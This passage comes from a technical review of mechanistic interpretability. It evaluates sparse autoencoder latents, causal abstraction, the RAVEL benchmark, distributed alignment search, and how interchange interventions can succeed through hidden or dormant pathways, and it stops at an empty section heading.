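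|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Whole heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt, but largely the same ones recur in every task. Latents and neurons are more specific to a task, but most of those that matter on one prompt aren't in the task's shared circuit. The latent circuits averaged 226 members and the neuron circuits 2,242, yet ablating either kind did similar damage.

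Reuse also varied between tasks. It was 41% for addition but only 2–5% for the logic puzzles and science questions. A dictionary four times as wide did not raise it on the three tasks the researchers rechecked. The latents weren't completely specific to their tasks either, since ablating another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks by 26–31%.

The clearest example comes from sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Tom". The shared circuit contained 256 latents, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each sentence's own top 10% of latents reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ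 from sentence to sentence.

The two results use different measures, so the shared latents might still have had an effect that accuracy didn't show. The fixed error terms could also have preserved some of the answer, but they can't be the whole explanation. Ablating the shared neuron circuit also left the accuracy unchanged, and neuron circuits have no error terms.

Sentences may share more latents in subject-verb agreement than in the name task. The circuits that Marks and colleagues found also worked on new sentences, so at least some of the same latents must matter across many sentences. For the name task, a list of recurring latents would support a claim about the template but miss most of the computation that chooses the name.

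## Swapping a city's country: the test set by causal abstraction

Ablating a set of latents can show that a behaviour depends on them, but not that they represent the concept in their label. Copying their values from one input to another tests this more directly. Suppose a language model continues "Paris is in the country of" with "France", and researchers have labelled some of its latents "country". They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", copy the values of those latents into the run on Paris and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the label is right, the model should now answer "Japan". With the same edit, it should still answer "Europe" to a prompt about Paris's continent and "French" to one about its language.

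### From a causal model to a score

These predictions come from a causal model, a small diagram of how the network might arrive at its answers. Here, the city determines three variables (country, continent and language), and the answer is whichever one the prompt is about. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a diagram correctly describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, so that researchers don't tell "just-so" stories unrelated to the network's internal workings.

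To run the test, researchers first choose an alignment, which assigns a part of the network to each variable. The part can be a set of neurons, a subspace or a set of latents. They then make the same change in both systems. In the causal model, they replace Paris's country with Tokyo's. In the network, they patch the aligned part with its value from the Tokyo run (an interchange intervention). Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two systems give the same answer:

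$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M_{F \leftarrow F(x'_i)}(x_i) = A_{V \leftarrow V(x'_i)}(x_i)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the network, $A$ is the causal model, $V$ is the variable, and $F$ is the part of the network aligned with $V$. The network answers the prompt $x_i$ (Paris), and $x'_i$ (Tokyo) supplies the new value.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from this example. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each. The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other city's value. The *isolation* score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The *disentanglement* score averages the two. The table shows what some simple edits would score when the two cities differ in every attribute.

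| Edit to the Paris run | Country | Language | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | France | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy everything from Tokyo | Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Break the activation | nonsense | nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy only the country | Japan | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary effect claim requires only that the output changes. An edit that broke the activation or turned "France" into "China" would meet that requirement. Either would fail this test, because the causal model predicts a particular answer to every question, including those whose answers should stay the same. A good score is therefore direct evidence for a concept claim. The swap also uses values the model produced on a real input, though Tokyo's country never occurs naturally with Paris's other attributes.

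The result depends on the causal model as well as the network. Being in Japan entails being in Asia, so a network might look up the country and derive the continent from it. Then a perfect swap of the country would also change the continent, and RAVEL would count that as a failure of isolation. A low isolation score can therefore mean either that the chosen latents mix two attributes or that the causal model is wrong.

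### Distributed alignment search

If the alignment is unknown, researchers can train one. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 for this purpose. It looks for a subspace of the activation, described by a matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular rows of length 1, and swaps only the part of the activation inside that subspace:

$$h_{new} = h + R^\top R\,(h_{source} - h)$$

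Suppose the Paris activation is (2, 1), the Tokyo activation is (4, 2), and $R$ is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Along $R$, Paris has the value 2 and Tokyo has 4. The swap gives (3.2, 2.6), which has Tokyo's value of 4 along $R$ and keeps Paris's value of 1 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The swap replaces only one variable but changes both neurons.

Training adjusts $R$ so that the swap produces the answer the causal model predicts. In the original method, the loss is the negative log-probability of the other city's value, "Japan" in this example. Huang and colleagues added a term for the attributes that should stay the same:

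$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{swap}(a_{source}) - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\log p_{swap}(o_{base})$$

where $a_{source}$ is the target attribute of the other city and $O$ is the set of other attributes, whose values $o_{base}$ belong to the original city.

DAS is trained on the answers that the benchmark scores, while an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations. Researchers therefore use DAS to estimate the best score a linear subspace could reach. The estimate may be too high, because a trained subspace can also produce the right answers through dormant pathways.

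### How SAE latents score

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama2-7B, using only questions that the model answered correctly without an edit. They edited the activation at the last token of the entity's name and reported each method's results at its best layer. The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, for entities and for prompt wordings that were not used in training.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
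|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons, chosen by a trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS with the isolation term | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score at least 50, so the SAE latents did slightly worse than no edit. Part of the reason may be how Huang and colleagues chose the latents. They trained a classifier to predict the attribute from the latents' activations and kept the ones with large weights, which ranks latents by their activations rather than by the effect of editing them. The SAE was also small, with 16,384 latents.

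Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any method. Country and language changed together under all five methods trained with labels, and so did latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Since the methods had different training objectives, the entanglement probably comes from the model. It also depended on the layer. When DAS with the isolation term targeted the country, the isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

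Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, chose latents by their effect. They gave every latent a trainable number $m$ and mixed its values on the two prompts:

$$z_{new} = \left(1-\sigma(m/T)\right) z_{base} + \sigma(m/T)\, z_{source}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps $m/T$ to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering $T$ during training pushes each latent towards being fully copied or fully kept. The test used four published SAEs and 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 could predict correctly. The table gives the results for the country swap at layer 1, in percent.

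| Units swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Apollo's SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Apollo's SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Bloom's SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |

The DAS result suggests that GPT-2 doesn't simply derive the continent from the country after this layer, since DAS could change one without changing the other. OpenAI's SAE was the only SAE that did about as well as neurons, and every SAE did much worse than DAS.

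Even the tie with neurons may mean little, because both edits came fairly close to copying the whole activation. The trained mask copied 89% of the neurons and about 70% of the active latents in OpenAI's SAE. Copying everything would change the country every time and keep the continent whenever the two cities share one. If the cities share a continent in nearly half the pairs, copying everything would score about the same as neurons and OpenAI's SAE did.

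Reconstruction errors account for some of the SAEs' poor results, because swapping a city's country can't succeed if the reconstruction has already lost the information about the city. Without any swap, replacing the activation with the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction at layer 1 preserved 95% of the model's knowledge of these cities' countries and continents. One of Apollo's SAEs preserved almost none.

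Newer SAEs on a larger model do better. Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and trained a mask on 7,000 examples using both the cause and isolation objectives. Matryoshka SAEs scored best and ReLU SAEs worst. Scores were higher with more than 400 active latents per token, above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts with each active latent.

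Chanin ran this version five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The average disentanglement score was 0.706, compared with 0.87 for the trained subspace that Karvonen and colleagues used as their reference. The disentanglement score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the cause score varied by 0.019. The isolation score must therefore have moved in the opposite direction by about the same amount, so the mask's balance between the two seems to vary from run to run. Chanin could not check whether a higher score means a better dictionary, because that would require knowing the model's true features.

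Karvonen and colleagues left the SAE's error term out of the edited activation, although they kept it in some of their other tests. Including it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02, probably because the error from the Paris run still contains some information about France. If so, omitting the error term makes the latents look more complete than they are.

### Dictionaries with random parts

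*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether a score of about 0.7 is good evidence that an SAE has learned the right units. It compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the second, the encoder's directions stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. In the third, the decoder directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

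They report that the baselines match trained SAEs on causal editing, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72. The fuller results for one design, BatchTopK, show that this is true of only one baseline:

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Random encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
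| Random decoder | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

At layer 12, training clearly improves on a fully random encoder or decoder. In the other two columns, every score is close to 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing, so the agreement shows only that the test isn't working at those sites.

The matching baseline is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as $0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$, where $r$ is the random start and $t$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can therefore give the latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, and it can also change the encoder freely. But tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the score only to 0.681, so small adjustments to random directions are enough to produce most of the result.

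The trained mask may explain why. Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma SAEs have 73,728 latents for an activation with 2,304 coordinates. With so many directions available, training a mask on thousands of examples can probably find a combination that shifts the country, even if no single latent represents it. Because the score depends on both the dictionary and the mask, anyone making a claim about the dictionary should compare the trained SAE with a random one under the same mask training, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend.

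### One latent, different effects

The masks also select far more than a few latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, a study from July 2026, ran Karvonen and colleagues' procedure for the country of a city on three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, and the masks selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of them. Most of these are inactive on any one prompt, but there are too many for a researcher to check that each one is about countries.

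The study then asked whether each selected latent does the same thing whenever it is active. The researchers ablated one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the model's logits, $\Delta_i$, for each context $i$. They measured agreement by the average cosine similarity between pairs of changes:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_k}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}$$

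$C$ is 1 if ablating a latent always moves the logits in the same direction, and close to zero if it moves them one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the other half. The researchers also checked for looser patterns, such as effects that stay within a few directions.

| SAE | Latents selected | Latents with enough data | One shared direction | A few directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
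| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 2,828 | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Almost none of the latents acts like a fixed steering direction. For most, the researchers found no simple pattern at all.

This isn't necessarily evidence against a country variable. A latent that carried the country for every city would have to support "France" on a Paris prompt and "Japan" on a Tokyo prompt, so ablating it should move different logits each time. The same study found clearer examples in tasks where the model must follow a rule given in the prompt. In one, where the prompt assigns labels to random words, ablating nine TopK latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. Yet across all such tasks, only 3 of 239 selected latents had one shared direction.

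A latent can therefore be essential to a task without having a constant effect on the output. Causal abstraction allows for this because it predicts the answer to each prompt, not the direction in which the logits should move. But a researcher who wants to steer with a single latent needs it to move the logits in a constant direction, and can't infer that it does from a good RAVEL score.

### Maps that can align anything

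Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) object to the theory itself in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. An alignment usually involves a map $\phi$ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps the coordinates assigned to "country" and then applies the inverse map, $\phi^{-1}$, to return to an activation. In DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues prove that with this freedom any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm.

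The proof needs some assumptions, which the paper describes as fairly weak. One is input-injectivity, meaning that different inputs produce different hidden activations. Another is output-surjectivity, meaning that each possible output can be produced by some hidden activation. The paper's definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs on unedited inputs.

The city example shows roughly why these assumptions give the map so much power. Suppose the activation on a Paris prompt contains nothing about France and only differs from the activation on every other prompt. A flexible enough map can work as a lookup table that turns that activation into "France, Europe, French". After the swap, the coordinates contain "Japan, Europe, French". Output-surjectivity guarantees that some activation makes the network answer "Japan", and the inverse map can return it, so the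 alignment is perfect even though the knowledge of geography is in the map.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. Language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% under nonlinear maps on the task of completing sentences like "Anna gave a book to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Perfect IIA under an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

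The usual reply is to require the map $\phi$ to be linear, which avoids the problem. Most published work already does this. The restriction makes sense if models store concepts in linear subspaces, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues accept that the restriction works but point to evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. They see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. An IIA score therefore always depends on an assumption about how the model encodes information, and researchers should state that assumption.

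How complex the map needs to be may still be informative. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the language models trained. Reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, on both the trained model and an untrained one, would do more than a single score to separate what the model has learned from what the map has learned.

The objection applies less to SAE latents because researchers train the dictionary before the test and without its answers, so the encoder can't become a lookup table for countries just to pass RAVEL. Researchers can only choose which latents to use. This gives them much less freedom than choosing an arbitrary map, although the random dictionaries show that it can still raise a score. If researchers fixed a short list of latents in advance and it scored well on new cities, that would be stronger evidence for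 a concept claim than the same score from a trained subspace.

A failure is harder to interpret with an SAE. Its reconstruction omits the error term, so it is not a reversible map and doesn't fit the formal definition exactly. A poor score might mean that the model has no separate country variable, or only that this dictionary divides it badly, and another training run could divide it differently. Running DAS at the same layer helps distinguish these explanations. In GPT-2, DAS separated country from continent where all four SAEs failed, which suggests that the dictionaries were at fault.

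## Right answers through pathways the model does not normally use

DAS is a fair benchmark for SAE latents only if the model itself uses the subspaces that DAS finds. DAS is trained to find a subspace where a swap produces the right answer, regardless of how the network arrives at it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can produce the right answer through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never affect.

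### A toy network with a dormant unit

Their example is a network with one input, $x$, and three hidden units. It computes

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

so the output $y$ always equals the input. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$ at all, which makes $h_1$ *causally disconnected*. The second unit is *dormant*. It is 0 on every input, but the output would change if something moved it. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

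We now swap the direction $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = -1$. The first two units are $(-1, 0)$ in the base run and $(1, 0)$ in the source run, so their values along this direction are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. The swap therefore adds $(1, 1)$ to the two units in the base run, which moves them to $(0, 1)$. The third unit stays at −1, so the output is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$. This is the right answer for the source input, and swapping $h_3$ would give the same output.

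Swapping $h_1$ alone changes nothing because the output ignores it, and swapping $h_2$ alone changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping along the diagonal works because it turns the difference in $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$. The effect claim is true, since this edit changes the output from −1 to 1, but the natural-mechanism claim is false because no input to this network changes $h_2$.

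### A direction in GPT-2 with more effect than its layer

Real models can have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix maps their activations to an output of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later in the model, although the activations can still differ along them between inputs.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction in the name task, where the model should complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

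They used DAS to find one direction for the name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's, and how often the answer changed. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| Part swapped | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
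|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, limited to what the name-copying heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name, but swapping one direction in it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, as it would in the toy network. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so DAS had not just memorised its training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding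 such a direction is therefore very weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

They consider the residual-stream direction genuine. It has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the name-copying heads attend, and its effect survives the removal test. Everything that earlier layers compute at that position also passes through the residual stream, so the signal cannot bypass the edit. In the MLP, by contrast, the normal signal bypasses the edited activation, as it bypasses $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the toy network.

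The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Editing one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called these directions an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that the geometry is common but reject the term "illusion". They regard such directions as discoveries about how a network distributes information across its units.

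Their main technical objection is that the removal test also rejects $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so any direction perpendicular to $(0, 2, 1)$ is disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of $(0, 0, 1)$, the $h_3$ direction, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the original effect.

That figure depends on not rescaling the vector after its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then keeps its whole effect, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. Even so, the removal test can't separate the genuine direction from the misleading diagonal in this network. The output depends on a single direction, and both vectors reduce to it once their disconnected parts are gone, so the diagonal also keeps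 its whole effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40%, which is more than the genuine direction keeps. The test is less limited in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, and the −8% for the whole MLP doesn't depend on the test.

Wu and colleagues also read the MLP experiment as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the swap changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They add that the preference measure can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure records a drop of about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

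The actual effect was larger than in that example. The average preference was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in logits would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for one component, because three components with the same effect would change the answer. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, and DAS only had to find some way to output the second fact's answer.

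The remaining disagreement is about cancellation. In the toy network, swapping along $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 2, and swapping along $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 2. One could say that the network contains two pathways that always cancel, or that it contains none. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the diagonal and $h_3$. For real models, they think exact cancellation between strong pathways is unlikely, especially if it has to occur in every MLP between two communicating components.

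Cancellation between components does occur in language models, as Ahmad and colleagues showed by measuring counterweights. But a pair of cancelling directions that also appears with random weights is poor evidence of something the model has learned. On either description, the two effects never reach the output separately in an unedited run, so the MLP swap doesn't support a claim about the mechanism the model normally uses. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

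### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

The residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which both sides accept, also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. This is common for learned directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain it with a first-order calculation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by about $w \cdot \Delta$, and swapping one direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by about

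$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

$$\max_d e(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

and the direction that reaches it lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. For $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the toy network, $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and $w = (0, 2)$. The whole has an effect of 0, the maximum is 2, and the halfway direction is exactly the misleading diagonal.

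In real models, the average change and the gradient are often nearly perpendicular. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between them in the last activation before the output was 79.7°. At that angle, the predicted maximum effect is about 3.3 times the effect of the whole change.

Whether DAS finds such a direction depends on its training loss. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the new answer becomes more probable, even after the edit's effect has exceeded that of replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this loss with a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the entire input. In fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, they edited the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the target effect. With cross-entropy, the effect of the DAS edit exceeded the target in 1,103 of 1,168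 combinations of model and task, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. With the squared error and the same starting directions, the effect was typically within about 3% of the target.

Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess, because the extra push is about the same for every input. On test prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of cities and their attributes, DAS exceeded the target in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction clearly could exceed it. This weakens the case for using DAS as the standard for SAE latents, although Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test the version of DAS that also penalizes changes to other attributes.

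The excess also appears inside the network. Across six small models, swapping the DAS direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one movie review, swapping the whole activation for the verb "cherished" at layer 10 produced about 0.1 of the total effect, while swapping only the DAS direction produced 0.86. Holding later attention patterns at their unedited values reduced the DAS effect to 0.09, so the learned direction had mostly worked by making the end of the prompt attend more to that word. Over all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the effect of whole-activation swaps.

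Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside the effect of swapping any learned direction. The whole-activation swap is a good reference because it involves no training and transfers everything the model computed at that site. To avoid understating the reference effect, they also swap the site together with another part of the same layer and measure how much the site adds to the effect. If swapping the whole activation has no effect but swapping the learned direction does, the direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses the site.

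This comparison flags the MLP direction in GPT-2 (46.7% against −8%). It would miss the misleading diagonal if the site included all three toy units, because swapping all three raises the output by 2, as the diagonal does. An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has one too. The comparison tests only whether the effect is larger than the network's own, and a natural-mechanism claim needs more evidence than that.

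### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Training can produce an unnatural activation, but so can combining coordinates from two ordinary ones. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$, we get $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate has an ordinary value.

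Grant and colleagues then checked three kinds of edit in language models. The first adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, the second replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and the third is a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. For all three, the distribution of edited activations differed from the natural one by more than two natural samples differ from each other. They say this divergence doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

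They call a divergence *harmless* if it does not affect later computation and *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on natural inputs. In the toy network, the swap moves $h_1$ from −1 to 0, which is harmless, and $h_2$ from 0 to 1, which is pernicious. The labels depend on the claim being made, because a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally works but not the claim that an edit can control the output.

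A second toy example shows that an edit can open a hidden pathway without any training. A small network answers "A" if at least one of three later units is active. One of those units computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ and is active only when the result is positive. The natural examples are:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The unit's result is 0 for both A examples and negative for both B examples, so it is never active. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's result to 0.5. The network then answers "A" entirely through this unit, which no natural example activates. For the second B example, the same edit activates a unit that one of the A examples also activates, so the same vector can work through a natural pathway on one input and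 a normally inactive one on another.

Hidden pathways can also cause mistakes that researchers would miss if they tested an edit in only one context. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, "C", that depends partly on a context value. With the context at 0, the edited B example still gives "A". With the context at 0.9, it gives "C", although an unedited run in that context would not.

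One remedy is to penalize DAS when a swapped activation is far from natural activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, since a small change in the wrong direction may be enough to activate one.

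### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by planting such pathways themselves in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

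Each planted unit responds to one direction $u$ in the input $\tilde{x}$ of a later MLP:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

They set the threshold $b$ above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt, so the planted units never changed the answer to an unedited prompt. After each edit, they could switch the units off and run the model again. If an edit that had succeeded now failed, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

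On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, although a large distance would be the obvious warning sign. They scored each possible sign by AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a genuine one. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas genuine successes often need a larger change.

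Their own test looks at what happens later in the network. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the edited run with every neuron held within its range and measures how much of the model's preference disappears:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{held})\right)}{\mathrm{median}\,|m_{natural}|}$$

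HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution, and $m$ is the difference in logits between the two answers. For example, suppose $m$ favors "she" by 4 in an edited run and by 1 when the neurons are held within their natural ranges, and a typical natural difference is 3. Then HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the natural ranges contributed as large a difference as an ordinary prompt produces.

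The next table gives AUROC ranges over the four models and two tasks. In three of the four designs, the planted units or the existing neurons they feed could leave their natural ranges. In the fourth, Liu and Chen spread the effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

| Test | Some neurons out of range | Only the combination unnatural |
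|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural ones, then holding neurons in range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because the test checks for exactly the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. They treat those designs as a sanity check. The last column is a harder test. Moving later activations towards the nearest natural ones helped on both Pythia models, but no test worked reliably on the pronoun task in Qwen. Detecting unnatural combinations of ordinary values is still an open problem.

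When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models where the planted pathways could push neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. They had made the pathways powerful, so this doesn't show how often DAS finds one in a normal model. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. On the pronoun task, at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

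The test found few successes with an HPC above 1 in unmodified models. With standard edits, they made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and there were none in Qwen. They were more common in Qwen when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it normally finds and from the one or four main directions of variation in the activations. About 30% of successes on subject-verb agreement (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) and 12–14% on the pronoun task (10 of 71 and 8 of 69) then had an HPC above 1, all at the last token. But this restricted search succeeded on only about 6% of the agreement examples and 3% of the pronoun examples, so these cases are few and unusual. In Pythia-6.9B, comparable searches that excluded only one main direction produced 2,232 successes, none with an HPC above 1.

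The low rates are good evidence against hidden pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but not against other kinds. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unnatural. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that much of the excess effect of DAS runs through attention. Standard edits in ordinary models could therefore depend on pathways that this test can't detect.

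### How far this applies to SAE latents

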